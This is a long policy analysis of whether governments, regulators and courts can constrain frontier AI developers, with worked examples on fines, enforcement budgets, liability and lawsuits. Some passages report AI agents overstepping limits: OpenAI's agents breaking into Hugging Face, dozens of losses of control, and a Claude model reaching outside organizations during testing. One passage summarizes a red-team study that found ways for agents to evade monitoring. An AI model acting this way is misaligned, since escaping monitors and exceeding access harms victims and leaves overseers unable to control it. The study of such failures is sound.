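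According to Lawfare, the executive branch is considering a self-regulatory organization for AI that would make legally binding rules for all frontier developers and enforce them under a government agency's supervision. As a permanent body, it could act without waiting for a president or Congress to take an interest each time. Critics fear that the industry would capture it, and Stigler's theory suggests that having so few members would increase that risk.

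## The view that political will matters more than money

Supporters of a third view think that both sides pay too much attention to size. A state can cancel a company's licenses, seize its property and jail its managers, and no company can do the same to a state. A government with determined leaders can therefore override even the richest company. On this view, wealth matters mainly when leaders have no reason to act, as often happens when voters are not paying attention.

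### Why business wins when voters are not watching

*Quiet Politics and Business Power* (Culpepper, 2011) contains the best-known version of this argument. It examines the rules on hostile takeovers, in which one company buys another against its managers' wishes. Thousands of people can lose their jobs in a takeover, but few voters take an interest in the rules. Political parties therefore gain little by taking up the subject, so they leave it to the managers.

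In the 1990s, managers dominated a Dutch committee on corporate governance. Unions had no seats, and companies ignored the committee's forty recommendations. Scholars of corporate finance treat it as a textbook failure of self-regulation, but *Quiet politics* (2011), a book review, points out that the managers kept their takeover defenses, which was what they most wanted.

Culpepper thinks managers win such contests through skilled lobbying and legislators' deference, and that campaign donations matter much less. A legislator who knows little about takeovers asks the people who do, and suffers no political damage for taking their advice. If the subject becomes prominent, the managers know as much as before, but legislators can lose votes by deferring to them, and rival parties have a reason to study the subject and propose something tougher. Culpepper contrasts this with executive pay, which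 voters notice. He summarizes that "business power goes down as political salience goes up", where salience means how much the public cares about an issue.

Stigler also thought that companies benefit from voters' inattention. He explained that inattention by how little each voter has at stake, which rarely changes, while Culpepper expects a scandal or a crisis to end it.

### Whether AI is prominent enough

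In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, 50 percent of Americans were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, up from 37 percent in 2021. Gallup found the same year that 80 percent wanted the government to keep rules on AI safety and data security even if that slowed AI development.

These polls measure what people think when asked, not how much they care. A voter can favor strict AI rules and still choose a candidate for her views on prices. A better test is Gallup's regular question about the country's most important problem, which people answer in their own words. Very few people named AI in 2025. Attention has probably grown, because AI became an issue in the 2026 midterm elections and many towns fought over data centers.

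Public attention also varies within AI policy. People come to meetings about electricity bills and noise from data centers, which are easy to understand. Hardly anyone comes to discuss which stages of training should count toward a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, although this determines which models California's law covers. If Culpepper is right, the companies should lose more often on data centers than on definitions. But public attention may not be enough even on data centers. In Saline township, the developers overcame a local vote by suing.

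### How China stopped Ant Group's share sale

In the autumn of 2020, the Chinese payments company Ant Group was about to raise some $34 billion in Shanghai and Hong Kong, which would have been the largest share sale in history. The offer valued Ant at more than $300 billion. In a speech in Shanghai on October 24, its founder, Jack Ma, accused regulators of stifling innovation and Chinese banks of thinking like pawnshops.

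Regulators summoned Ma on November 2 and published draft rules for online lending the same day. Ant arranged loans for hundreds of millions of people but kept only about 2 percent of the lending on its own books, and banks and investors carried the rest. The draft rules would have required Ant to fund at least 30 percent of the loans it made jointly with banks. On November 3, two days before trading was due to start, the Shanghai exchange suspended the listing, and Ant then halted the Hong Kong sale. The Wall Street Journal later reported that President Xi Jinping had made the decision personally.

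Regulators then ordered Ant to restructure as a financial holding company under the central bank's supervision. In 2021 they fined Ant's affiliate Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan, about $2.8 billion, for abusing its market position. Ma gave up control of Ant in 2023, and regulators fined the company about $1 billion that July. The same month, Ant offered to buy back shares at a price that valued it at just under $80 billion, roughly a quarter of its value in 2020.

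This is the clearest case of a government defeating a very rich company. Ant could not delay the government's action, despite its money and its popularity with investors. The case supports the claim that leaders can override companies, but not Culpepper's account of when they do, because voters played no part. It also comes from a country where the courts do not restrain the ruling party. The government later needed business again, and after several years of weak private investment, Xi invited Ma to a televised meeting with entrepreneurs in February 2025. Fear of losing investment may have helped to end the crackdown, although it had not prevented it.

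### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

The US government had less success when it pressured Anthropic. In the autumn of 2025 the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, asked Anthropic to remove all limits on how the military could use Claude. Anthropic agreed to drop most of them, but not its bans on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons.

On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to comply. According to the ruling of the US District Court for the Northern District of California, he made two threats that are hard to reconcile: to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk and cut it off from government work, or to use the Defense Production Act to declare it essential to national security and force it to supply Claude without limits.

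Anthropic refused publicly on February 26. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump announced the ban on federal use of its products, giving departments such as Defense up to six months to phase them out. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if Anthropic did not help with the transition. Hegseth's order to military contractors followed a little over an hour later. Several agencies cut off Claude within days, and more than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with questions and doubts. The company feared losing billions of dollars in 2026 revenue.

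The government kept negotiating with Anthropic even as it punished the company, and some officials still wanted its products. On March 4, a day after Hegseth formally signed the designation, Under Secretary Emil Michael emailed Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to say "I think we are very close here". In April, the press reported that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun using Anthropic's new Mythos model.

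Hegseth had used two different procurement laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts:

- In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin suspended the president's ban, Hegseth's order to contractors and the first designation on March 26. She struck them down on August 27, finding that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism.
- In Washington, the appeals court refused on April 8 to suspend the second designation. It weighed "financial harm to a single private company" against judges managing military procurement during a war, as Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* recounts. The court upheld the designation on September 25.

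The two courts disagreed about the risk from Anthropic's models as well as the wording of the laws. Lin found it undisputed that Anthropic cannot alter or shut down a model once the military has installed it. The government argued instead that Anthropic might secretly build its own moral views into a model beforehand, but Lin found no evidence for this. The majority in Washington deferred to Hegseth's fear that "overly constrained" models might shut down during an operation, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

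The second designation survived, so Anthropic still cannot supply the systems it covers. The Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* reports that Michael insisted after Lin's ruling that the company remained a supply chain risk. The Pentagon planned to finish moving its classified work to other models by October, according to Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026).

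On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court in Washington to rehear the case, and the court had not announced a decision by late November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree to rehear it, because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

The Pentagon could stop buying Claude, but it could not make Anthropic drop the two bans. Under the definition of governance leverage, this was a failure, even though the president and the defense secretary had both publicly committed themselves. Anthropic could hold out partly because it had money. It raised $30 billion from investors the same month, and most of its customers had nothing to do with the military. A small contractor that depended on Pentagon work might have given in before a judge could intervene.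 But Anthropic also needed the courts, because Hegseth's order could have cost it far more than one contract if Lin had not suspended it within a month.

The case also fits Culpepper's theory poorly. Anthropic explained its position in an essay, an interview and a public statement, and Michael complained in his official memo that the company was using the negotiations for public relations. Anthropic seems to have used publicity to strengthen its position. Culpepper's rule fits best when the public dislikes what a company wants, but Anthropic was refusing to help with mass surveillance of Americans, which was probably easier to defend in public than in a private negotiation.

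### The request to pause cryptography research

The government put a different kind of pressure on the developers over cryptography, the mathematics that protects bank payments and private messages. During 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told officials that their models were making unexpectedly fast progress on problems whose solutions could help break encryption. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the Trump administration asked them to pause this work, but VandeHei could not establish whether all of them did. The NSA has since disputed reports that it asked for a pause (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*).

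In a joint statement on December 5, OpenAI and Anthropic said their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The companies said they had told the government promptly and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They also said they had restricted access to the findings, withheld their methods and exact timelines, and begun adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks.

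The companies did not say that they had paused the research or been asked to. They defended it as good practice, saying that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act. They also cited cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries.

It is hard to tell how much leverage the government had. Security researchers often keep the details of a flaw secret until people can fix it, so the companies might have withheld their methods anyway. A pause would be much better evidence of leverage, since the companies publicly argue against slowing down.

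The episode suggests a limit to the idea that business gets its way when the public isn't paying attention. The public knew nothing about these discussions for months, yet officials did not simply defer to the companies. This is probably because an agency with its own experts has less need to ask the industry what to do. VandeHei describes the NSA as the only federal agency with the skills and staff to test the most capable models. He also reports that it examines unreleased models more closely than the public knew, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them.

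### Coercion and lawful constraint

A government can have a lot of leverage and use it badly. Under lawful constraint, officials apply a rule that was public beforehand and covers everyone in the same position, they give reasons, and an independent court can overrule them. Coercion by the executive branch may have none of these features. A company then has to guess what officials want, and pleasing them may matter more than running a safe business.

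| Case | Legal basis | Could a court overrule it? | What the government got |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant Group, 2020 | Draft rules published a day earlier | Not in practice | Ant halted its share sale and restructured |
| Pentagon and Anthropic, 2026 | Two procurement laws | Yes, and one did | Freedom to exclude Claude, but not the uses it wanted |
| Export directive, June 2026 | Export control law, applied in a new way | Yes, and a customer sued | Anthropic shut off two models for 18 days |
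| Cryptography, 2026 | None made public | There was no public order to challenge | Secrecy about the findings, and possibly a pause |

The Pentagon case shows why the legal basis matters. Under the law that Lin considered, the defense secretary must find in writing that no less intrusive measure would work before he excludes a supplier. Lin found nothing in the record about alternatives the department had considered. The government's whole justification was a four-page memo, written after Trump and Hegseth had announced their bans. She ruled that national security is "not a blank check to punish and retaliate against government critics".

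At the May hearing in Washington, Anthropic's lawyer suggested that the government could simply not buy Claude if it did not meet the government's needs, according to Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). A bipartisan group of former officials has warned in a legal brief that the appeals court's ruling will "threaten all defense contractors", as Vincent reported in October. The government's pressure on Anthropic was also aimed at removing safety limits, so people who want tighter control of AI companies should not assume that a stronger executive will push those companies toward caution.

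The case for executive discretion rests on speed and secrecy. Laws take months or years to pass, while the Commerce Department's June directive took effect the same day, and officials could hardly have held a public hearing on how to break encryption. VandeHei calls the government's handling of the cryptography findings "smart, proactive thinking". But a law can also allow for secrecy. Congress could authorize the NSA to review models in secret, set the criteria, and require the agency to justify each refusal to a court or a congressional committee.

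### What would show that political will decides

If political will matters more than money, a company's success in influencing policy should depend on the issue and on who holds office. The same company should win disputes over obscure legal definitions but lose on prominent questions, and a rise in its valuation should make little difference. Restrictions that aren't written into law should also weaken when leaders lose interest.

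The view is hard to disprove, because supporters can judge a government's will by whether it won. A fair test has to measure will before the outcome is known, for example by counting public commitments. The Ant Group case only partly meets that standard, because Xi made no public threat beforehand. The Pentagon dispute counts against the view, since Hegseth wrote that his position "will never waver" and still did not get his terms. Supporters could answer that he never carried out his threat to use the Defense Production Act, and that the judge who stopped him was also part of the state. The second answer would weaken the view considerably, because it implies that no single leader's will is enough.

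Critics' more basic objection is that money helps create or prevent political will. According to research on quiet politics summarized by FAOS (2021), issues become prominent because people make them so, and businesses have several strategies for keeping politics quiet. An AI company can pay for research that presents regulation as a technical matter, or ask for an expert committee instead of a public inquiry. A super PAC can run advertisements about immigration against a candidate who favors strict AI laws, so that she loses without voters ever hearing about AI. If that works, the next legislature will have fewer members willing to act.

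Culpepper's later work gives this objection some support. After a decade in which populists had made politics noisier, he concluded that quiet politics was "alive and well". He also described the media as the central link between politicians and the public, so anyone who can influence coverage can affect which issues become prominent.

The objection is strongest before leaders have made up their minds. Money can keep a subject off the agenda for years, but it is less effective against an official who has already decided to act. Ma's money did not stop officials from acting against him within ten days. Money also works poorly when events attract attention by themselves. No amount of advertising could have suppressed for long the news that AI had found weaknesses in internet encryption.

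## Whether regulators can detect violations and make penalties hurt

The National Security Agency could judge the cryptography findings for itself because it employs cryptographers. Most offices that enforce AI safety laws are small and new, and their main penalty is a fine.

The economist Gary Becker set out the reasoning behind expected penalties in 1968. Call the company's gain from breaking a rule G, the penalty F, and the probability of having to pay it p. Breaking the rule pays when the gain exceeds the expected penalty:

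G > p × F

The formula leaves out conscience and lost customers. It describes a company that cares only about money and estimates its chances correctly.

### The largest fines the laws allow

Three American states and the European Union have set fines for developers of the most capable models:

| Law | Maximum fine | Enforcement begins |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | $1 million per violation | January 1, 2026 |
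| New York RAISE Act | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | January 1, 2027 (audit duty from January 1, 2028) |
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | August 2, 2026 |

The California figure comes from the text of the law in AGORA, and the start date from Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). New York's fines are in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. The Illinois fines are in the Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* gives the same amounts for the signed law.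 The European fines are in the European Commission's *Article 101*.

Under all three state laws, a large developer can owe a fine if it does not publish or submit a required document, misleads people about catastrophic risk, fails to report a critical safety incident, or breaks its own published safety framework. Illinois adds a fine for skipping the yearly audit. In each state, only the attorney general can sue for these penalties.

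The fines in California and New York were originally ten times as large. A California State Assembly analysis lists a cut from $10 million among the changes to SB 53. PYMNTS described New York's original penalties as $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

None of the three state laws defines how to count violations. If a developer leaves a required risk summary out of its reports on six models, a court could find one violation or six. The count could multiply the total fine, but it would take hundreds of violations for the fine to matter to a trillion-dollar company.

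### What a fine costs a company that earns $17 billion a quarter

Anthropic is a convenient example because its accounts are public. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, or about $128,000 a minute, so it took in the equivalent of California's maximum fine in about eight minutes. Illinois will also charge developers $1,000 a day for operating without filing a disclosure statement, which Anthropic took in every half second.

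The European fine is much larger. At its third-quarter pace, Anthropic would take in $68 billion a year, and 3 percent of that is about $2 billion.

To estimate how likely each fine would have to be to deter a violation, suppose a rule required Anthropic to delay a new model for 60 days, and the delay would cost it 10 percent of its revenue over that time (an invented figure). Anthropic's revenue is about $11.1 billion in 60 days, so releasing the model early would gain it about $1.1 billion.

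| Fine | Time Anthropic needs to earn it | Probability needed to deter a $1.1 billion gain |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 8 minutes | Impossible, even at 100 percent |
| $3 million | 23 minutes | Impossible |
| $30 million (New York's original maximum) | 4 hours | Impossible |
| $2.04 billion (3 percent of $68 billion) | 11 days | 54 percent |

The conclusion about state fines hardly depends on the invented figure. If the delay cost only 1 percent of revenue, the gain would be $111 million, still far more than any of the state fines. New York's original fines, which were ten times larger, would also have been less than the gain, so the cut made little difference to a company of this size.

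The European result is much more sensitive to how much revenue a delay would cost. If the delay cost 2 percent of revenue, a company that broke the rules to avoid it would gain about $220 million, and an 11 percent chance of the full fine would deter the violation. The gain could be smaller than the lost revenue, because some customers would buy later, or larger if they switched to a rival for good.

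Rapid growth also weakens the European fine. The 3 percent applies to revenue in "the preceding financial year", which in EU competition cases means the year before the decision. Anthropic earned $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 and about $4.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026. If its revenue rose every quarter, it earned less than $9 billion in 2025, and the Commission's maximum fine in 2026 is under $270 million. The limit would rise to about $1.5 billion in 2027 if revenue in the last quarter of 2026 matches the third quarter's. The probability needed to deter the early release would then be about 73 percent.

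The Commission may also fine a company less than the maximum. It has to consider how serious the breach was, how long it lasted, and any commitments the company made under a code of practice.

### Rules that are cheap to obey

A $1 million fine can still deter violations when obeying the rule costs little. If a transparency report takes $200,000 of staff time, the fine deters a company from skipping it as long as the chance of paying is above 20 percent. A missing report is also easy to notice, because anyone can look for it on the company's website.

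The fine deters companies least when their safety frameworks would delay or block a valuable release. If a developer has promised not to release a model until outside testers have finished, and the testers ask for 60 more days, releasing it anyway would break the framework and therefore the law. But all three states let the developer change the framework instead, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The laws therefore give companies more incentive to be honest about their rules than to keep them strict.

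A finding that a company lied about safety could cost it far more than the fine. If Anthropic lost 1 percent of a quarter's sales because customers stopped trusting it, that would be $170 million. The regulator's leverage would then come mainly from the investigation and the publicity, not the fine. It would have this leverage only if customers cared about the violation, and those who want the most capable model may not mind that it was released early.

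### How an incident becomes a fine

A company pays a fine only if somebody notices the violation, the regulator obtains evidence, the law covers what happened, and the fine survives an appeal. If each of these four steps has a 70 percent chance of success, the probability of paying is only 24 percent. A $2.04 billion fine would then have an expected cost of $490 million, less than half the gain from the early release in the example.

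The attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face in July 2026 shows that enforcement can stall at detection. Hugging Face discovered the attack itself. OpenAI says it learned what its agents were doing only when Hugging Face told it, days later, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. If the developer did not know, a regulator that relies on the developer's reports could not have known either. An attack on an outside company is relatively easy to discover, because the victim has its own security staff. People outside OpenAI might not notice if its agents misbehaved only on its own computers.

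Getting the evidence took longer. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena at the end of September (*Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). The complaint alleges that OpenAI answered with public information, blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but refused to give details of all the incidents. No court has ruled on these allegations. Still, the figure of 80 came out only after the state began to investigate.

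If all 80 were violations, the maximum penalty under New York's schedule would be $238 million, which OpenAI earns in less than two days. Most of them would probably not count, because New York and Illinois, like California, cover a loss of control only if it causes death or injury. The state laws also cover a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and clearly raises the risk of catastrophe. Without the details, nobody outside OpenAI can tell how many of the 80 fit that description.

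California's choice of laws suggests that SB 53 adds little in such a case. The state accuses OpenAI of failing to follow its own internal policies, which sounds like the kind of failure SB 53 punishes, but the complaint's title page cites much older state laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. SB 53 may still matter indirectly, because the unfair competition law lets the state sue over business practices that break other laws.

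European officials have more power but face a similar problem. The AI Office, which enforces the AI Act against model developers for the European Commission, gained its powers on August 2. It sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. It later asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's incidents, in which a Claude model had also gained access to three outside organizations during testing. The office asked because the companies had volunteered documents that it considered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report.

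By December 6 the Commission was still assessing OpenAI's and Anthropic's replies. It may open formal investigations in December or January, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. Legal experts doubt that the AI Act applies, because it exempts research and both companies' models escaped during tests. Officials may argue that the companies failed to assess the risks of their internal research. If that argument fails, the Act's fines won't apply to incidents of this kind, however large the fines are or however good the evidence is.

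The Commission does have one advantage over the states, because it can impose the same 3 percent fine on a company that withholds information, gives misleading answers or refuses access to a model. A developer facing a large fine for a violation therefore can't count on a smaller one for hiding it. Under the state AI laws, the maximum fine for failing to report an incident is $1 million or $3 million, a small penalty for concealing a serious incident.

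### The regulators' money and staff

The public bodies that check frontier models have tiny budgets compared with what the developers spend. Some of the figures below are one or two years old, and the budgets may have grown since.

| Body | Resources | How it gets information |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | About £66 million a year and over 100 technical staff (2025) | Agreements with developers |
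| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Up to $10 million for its predecessor (2024) | Agreements with developers |
| EU AI Office | Over 125 staff, some of whom work on other subjects (2025) | Legal power to demand documents and model access |
| New York's new AI office | Will charge developers for its costs from 2027 | Required filings and incident reports |
| Illinois Emergency Management Agency | Will charge developers for its costs from 2027 | Required filings, and audits from 2028 |
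| California Office of Emergency Services | No charge to developers under SB 53 | Required filings and incident reports |

In half a day, Anthropic takes in more than the British institute's yearly budget. It spent about $50 million a day on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, so two days of that spending would also exceed the institute's budget.

The gap in computing power is wide too. Britain's Isambard-AI, the national supercomputer on which the institute can run experiments, has 5,448 Nvidia chips, each roughly as fast as an H100. If the institute had the whole machine to itself, a training run of 10²⁶ operations would take about a year and a half. But testing a finished model takes far less compute than training one, so an evaluator needs only enough to run the model many times. It also needs permission to use versions without the usual safeguards.

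A shortage of skilled staff may limit regulators even more. In 2025 the British institute offered most of its researchers between £65,000 and £145,000. According to press reports that year, OpenAI's average stock award was about $1.5 million per employee, roughly eight times the top of that range. Some researchers accept lower pay because they want to work in the public interest, and the institute has hired people from leading developers. An agency that relies on that motivation will still struggle to keep its best staff for long.

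New York and Illinois will each divide the cost of administering their laws among the large developers. If New York hired 100 specialists at a full cost of $500,000 each per year, and five developers split the $50 million bill equally, each would pay $10 million a year, which Anthropic earns in 78 minutes. Developers could not plausibly say this is unaffordable, and the office would not have to compete with schools and hospitals for money.

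New York's design has another advantage. The office can write its own rules and sits inside the state's Department of Financial Services, which already supervises banks and insurers (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). California and Illinois send incident reports to emergency management agencies, which have more experience with disasters such as wildfires and floods than with companies' internal records.

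More staff would raise the probability of detection only if they could inspect the companies. New York's law gives its office regular documents, including each developer's own quarterly summary of the risks from models it uses internally. More specialists could spot contradictions in a summary, but they could not see what the developer left out.

### Checks that depend on the company's permission

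Outside evaluators have found serious problems when developers gave them access. In October 2026, METR published *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, which tested the system OpenAI used in July to monitor its own AI agents. One researcher from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, had deep access for three weeks. They found several ways for an agent to avoid the monitoring. They also found that when testing began, OpenAI was not monitoring any of its reinforcement learning runs, although models act in these runs and learn from the results.

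OpenAI now monitors every such run for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. Two people found an important gap in three weeks, and the company has closed at least part of it without paying a fine. This is good evidence that detection does not require a huge agency. It is weaker evidence that voluntary checks are enough, because OpenAI was also facing a state investigation and had just had a very public failure. A company with more to hide could have refused to let the researchers in, or let them publish less.

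The law can require developers to allow outside inspection instead of leaving it to their permission. In Europe, the Commission may evaluate a model itself and restrict its sale (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). From 2028, Illinois will require every large developer to hire an independent auditor each year. The auditor must have access to all the materials it reasonably needs. The auditor and developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result.

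The Illinois audits leave the developer a lot of control. It chooses the auditor, and it may forbid copying, restrict note taking and require the auditor to read documents on its premises. It may also redact the report it sends to the state. The auditor checks whether the developer follows its own framework and the law's other requirements, so a developer with a weak framework can pass the audit with an unsafe model.

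Letting companies choose and pay their own inspectors has worked badly elsewhere. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories hired private auditors to measure their pollution, and the auditors regularly reported levels just below the legal limit when the true levels were above it. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment in which researchers assigned auditors to a randomly chosen group of factories, paid the auditors from a central fund and had some of their readings checked. These auditors reported much more truthfully, and the factories then polluted less.

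An AI audit is harder to check than a smoke reading, so auditors may be more tempted to please the client. Illinois could copy the Gujarat reform cheaply. The state will collect fees from developers starting in January 2027, and legislators could let it use that money to assign and pay the auditors itself.

All three states' rules require developers to report incidents, but employees can also reveal incidents that a company has decided not to report. California forbids developers to punish employees who warn the attorney general about a catastrophic danger or a violation of SB 53, and it requires large developers to offer an anonymous internal reporting channel. The main protection covers only staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer on another team who noticed a problem would have to rely on more general whistleblower law.

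SB 53 offers informants no reward either. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays them 10 to 30 percent of what it collects in large cases. At that rate, an informant would receive at most $300,000 from California's largest fine, which might not make up for losing a job at a frontier developer. Low fines would therefore make a reward program less effective at improving detection.

### Harm larger than a company can pay for

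Even if regulators detected every violation, penalties would not always deter companies, because a company cannot pay more than it has. The economist Steven Shavell analyzed this problem in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). A company that might cause more harm than it can pay for disregards the excess, so it spends too little on safety and takes on too many risky activities.

Suppose a safety measure would cut the chance of an accident from 0.3 percent to 0.2 percent, and the company would have to pay for all the harm up to the limit of its assets. The measure is worth 0.1 percent of the harm, but its value to the company is 0.1 percent of what the company would have to pay. The table compares a start-up that has $50 million with a company that has $264 billion, about what Anthropic had in cash and credit after its share sale.

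| Harm from the accident | Value of the measure to society | Value to the start-up | Value to the rich company |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $1 million | $50,000 | $1 million |
| $1 trillion | $1 billion | $50,000 | $264 million |

The rich company has exactly the right incentive to prevent the $1 billion accident, while the start-up has almost none. This supports the view that scale makes companies easier to govern. But to guard against the $1 trillion accident, the rich company would still pay no more than $264 million for a measure worth $1 billion.

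Anthropic's owners may have more at stake than the company's cash. If a judgment bankrupted Anthropic, they would lose their shares, which were worth $1.6 trillion on the second day of trading. A high valuation can therefore make owners more careful, even though a court could not collect it. But some disasters would cost more than the shares are worth. The economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers estimated in 2020 that COVID-19 would cost the United States about $16 trillion. If an AI model helped someone start a pandemic of that size, the owners of a developer worth $1.6 trillion could lose at most about a tenth of the cost.

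Shavell found that the legal standard affects whether a company takes precautions. Under strict liability, a company pays for any harm it causes, while under negligence it pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. Suppose the measure in the example costs $600 million and the possible harm is $1 trillion. Under strict liability, the rich company would not take the measure, because doing so would reduce its expected payments by only $264 million. Under negligence, the company would take it if courts considered the measure reasonable care, because it would then owe nothing for the harm. Without the measure, it would face a 0.3 percent chance of losing $264 billion, an expected loss of $792 million.

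This result depends on courts knowing what reasonable care is. Judges may have little basis for deciding that, because developers' methods change every few months and no American law yet defines an adequate level of safety. A company will take only weak precautions if it expects courts to accept them.

Compulsory insurance is another answer. Shavell noted that companies with too few assets to pay for the harm they might cause have little reason to insure voluntarily, because part of the premium would cover harm that they could otherwise leave to the victims. The United States requires the owners of large nuclear plants to carry about $500 million of private insurance per site, and the industry shares further costs up to a total of roughly $16 billion. Similar coverage for AI would help with a billion-dollar accident but would pay for only a small part of a trillion-dollar one.

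The state AI laws leave a similar gap by design. They define a catastrophe as an incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion of damage, yet the fine for breaking a safety framework stays at $1 million or $3 million however much harm follows. Victims may be able to sue separately, but neither fines nor lawsuits are enough for the largest harms, so a government has to stop the dangerous activity beforehand. That requires inspectors who can examine a model before its release and officials who can block the release.

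### The enforcement record that would settle the question

There is little evidence yet of how frontier developers respond to these fines. New York and Illinois cannot impose theirs before 2027, the Commission has not yet opened a formal case against OpenAI or Anthropic, and California sued OpenAI under older laws.

A low number of fines could mean that companies obey the law or that regulators miss most violations. Random inspections would show which. If inspectors picked models at random and found violations in 20 percent of them, while ordinary enforcement had caught violations in 1 percent, regulators would be detecting about one violation in twenty. A company could then estimate its chance of being caught, and a legislature could set fines high enough to make up for the violations that go undetected. None of the three state laws requires random inspections.

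Outsiders will learn less from the official reports. California must produce a yearly report on the critical safety incidents it has reviewed from January 2027, and New York must do the same from 2028. Both states will combine the figures and remove companies' names, so readers will learn whether incident reports are arriving, but not whether a particular developer keeps breaking the rules.

Penalties would be shown to work if a developer gave up something worth more than the fine it faced. For instance, it might delay a valuable model because testing was unfinished, and its internal records might show that managers did so because they feared the law. If a company paid the maximum, carried on and later paid the $3 million rate for a repeat violation, that would be strong evidence for the view that scale puts companies beyond control.

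The European cases could be the first test. A fine close to 3 percent, upheld by the Court of Justice, would show that a regulator can detect a violation inside a developer's own research and make it expensive. The court can also cancel, reduce or increase the fine, so the outcome would not be settled for some years after the Commission's decision. If judges accept that the research exemption covers the summer's escapes, Europe will need to change the law before its fines can deter another escape.

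## Whether courts can change what the companies do

An injunction is harder for a rich company to live with than an order to pay, because a judge can punish disobedience with daily fines that keep rising, or jail the managers responsible. AI companies have faced both kinds of case:

| Case | Claim | Remedy sought | Time taken | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bartz v. Anthropic | Anthropic copied pirated books | Damages | 13 months to a settlement, 23 to final approval | $1.5 billion and destruction of the pirated files |
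| Delaware and California reviews of OpenAI | A restructuring threatened a charity's mission and assets | Conditions on the restructuring | A year in Delaware, a year and a half in California | OpenAI changed its plan and accepted conditions |
| Musk v. OpenAI | OpenAI abandoned its charitable mission | $150 billion | 21 months | Jury rejected the suit |
| xAI v. OpenAI | OpenAI took trade secrets | Damages and an injunction | 9 months | Dismissed |
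| Programmers v. OpenAI and Microsoft | The companies took source code | Damages and an injunction | Almost 4 years | Dismissed, and upheld on appeal |
| xAI v. California | A law on disclosing training data is invalid | An injunction against the law | Since December 2025 | Trial judge refused, and xAI appealed |
| Florida and eight other states v. OpenAI | ChatGPT harmed children and misled adults | In Florida, penalties, damages, profits and an injunction | Since June and October 2026 | Pending |
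| California v. OpenAI | Unsafe testing led to the Hugging Face break-in | Penalties, profits and changes to OpenAI's practices | Since November 2026 | Pending |
| United States v. Google | Google kept an illegal monopoly in search | Sale of the Chrome browser, among other things | Almost 5 years to the ruling on remedies | Contract limits and data sharing, and both sides appealed |

### The $1.5 billion copyright settlement

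The novelist Andrea Bartz and two other authors sued Anthropic in 2024 for training Claude on pirated copies of their books. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that the training itself was fair use, which copyright law allows without the owner's permission. But he found that Anthropic had broken the law by storing more than 7 million pirated books in a "central library", according to Claims Journal's *Judge Approves Anthropic's $1.5B Settlement of Copyright Lawsuit* (2026). A jury was to decide in December what Anthropic owed.

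In September Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of some 482,000 books, according to the Associated Press' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026). The law allows up to $150,000 per work for deliberate infringement, so a jury could have awarded up to about $72 billion for the same books. Three days before the settlement became public, Anthropic announced a $13 billion funding round.

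| Compared with | Settlement of $1.5 billion | Maximum award of $72 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Valuation of $183 billion | 0.8 percent | 39 percent |
| Latest funding round of $13 billion | 12 percent | 5.5 times |
| Revenue of $1.4 billion that quarter | 107 percent | 51 times |

The settlement cost more than Anthropic took in that quarter, though it was small relative to the company's valuation. The maximum award would probably have bankrupted the company, which helps explain why it settled even though it had already won the argument about training.

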